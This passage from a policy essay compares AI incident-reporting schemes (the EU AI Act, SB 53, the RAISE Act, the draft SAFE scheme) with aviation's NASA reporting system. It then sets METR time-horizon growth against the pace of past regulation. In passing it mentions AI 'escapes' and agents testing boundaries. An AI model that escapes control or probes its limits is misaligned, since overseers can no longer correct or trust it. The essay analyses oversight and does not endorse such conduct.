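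| System | Who receives reports | Immunity for the reporter | Power to act on a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office | None | The Commission can require changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | None | The office can pass reports on; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | State AI office | None | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
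| SAFE (draft) | Body run by participating organisations | None | Recommendations only |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes | Alerts only; the FAA can order changes |

SAFE would lack two of the features that make the aviation system work. The first is a neutral recipient for reports. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina recommends keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public by default, since many developers will never be members.

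The other is immunity. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that legislators would offer it to AI companies after a summer of escapes. A more basic problem is that an AI company faces few penalties for a near miss, so a promise not to punish it would give it little reason to report one. The FAA could offer pilots immunity because it could otherwise suspend their licences. Immunity would encourage AI companies to report near misses only after governments had adopted rules that the companies might break.

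SAFE also differs in expecting reports from organisations, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. A closer copy of the aviation system would let engineers report directly and protect them from their employers. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a possible incident internally, and in September it published its first six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, but the company decides which cases to publish.

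Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects reports of near misses to be the most useful, because nobody otherwise hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. But someone still has to act on the reports, and the FAA failed to act on its own about helicopters near Washington. Neither SAFE nor California's emergency office could order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

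### How far AI could advance during a response

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 54-fold (23 ÷ 4 = 5.75 doublings) in 23 months, the time between the Berg letter of 1974 and NIH's guidelines. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates at 89 days since 2024 but about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

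| Doubling time | Doublings in 23 months | Growth | A 16-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7.8 | about 230 times | nearly two years of full-time work |
| 4 months | 5.75 | about 54 times | about five months |
| 7 months | 3.3 | about 10 times | about four weeks |

In 1976 NIH was regulating much the same experiments that Berg's committee had described two years earlier. An AI regulator that took two years to act would face systems far more capable than those that prompted the warning, even at the slowest of these rates. Expert assessments have the same problem. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between annual reports and about 4,000-fold in the four years between the ozone treaty's assessments.

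The calculation cannot be extended to longer periods. At the same rate, task length would double about 40 times in the 13 years between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol, growing from 16 hours to more than a billion years. The trend must slow or lose its meaning well before then, and nobody knows when that will happen.

The time horizon of frontier models is already hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. In spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. A correction in March had also lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent, but this matters less because time horizons are growing fast enough to make up that loss in about six weeks. The larger weakness is that the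 time horizon measures ability, not danger. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for some jobs, and a long task may be harmless.

Forecasts of when AI will become transformative differ by more than two decades, though they are for different events. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In July 2026, Metaculus users forecast the first general AI system for October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert chose 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. The Institute thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

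If the main harm from AI is 24 years away, governments could take as long to act as they did on CFCs and still be a decade early. If it is two years away, a response as slow as the federal spray-can ban or the Montreal Protocol would come too late, and one that took as long as NIH's guidelines did after the Berg letter would come only a month before the harm. Controls on AI could work faster than controls on CFCs, which stay in the air for decades. A company can stop a training run the same day, although it cannot recall weights it has already published.
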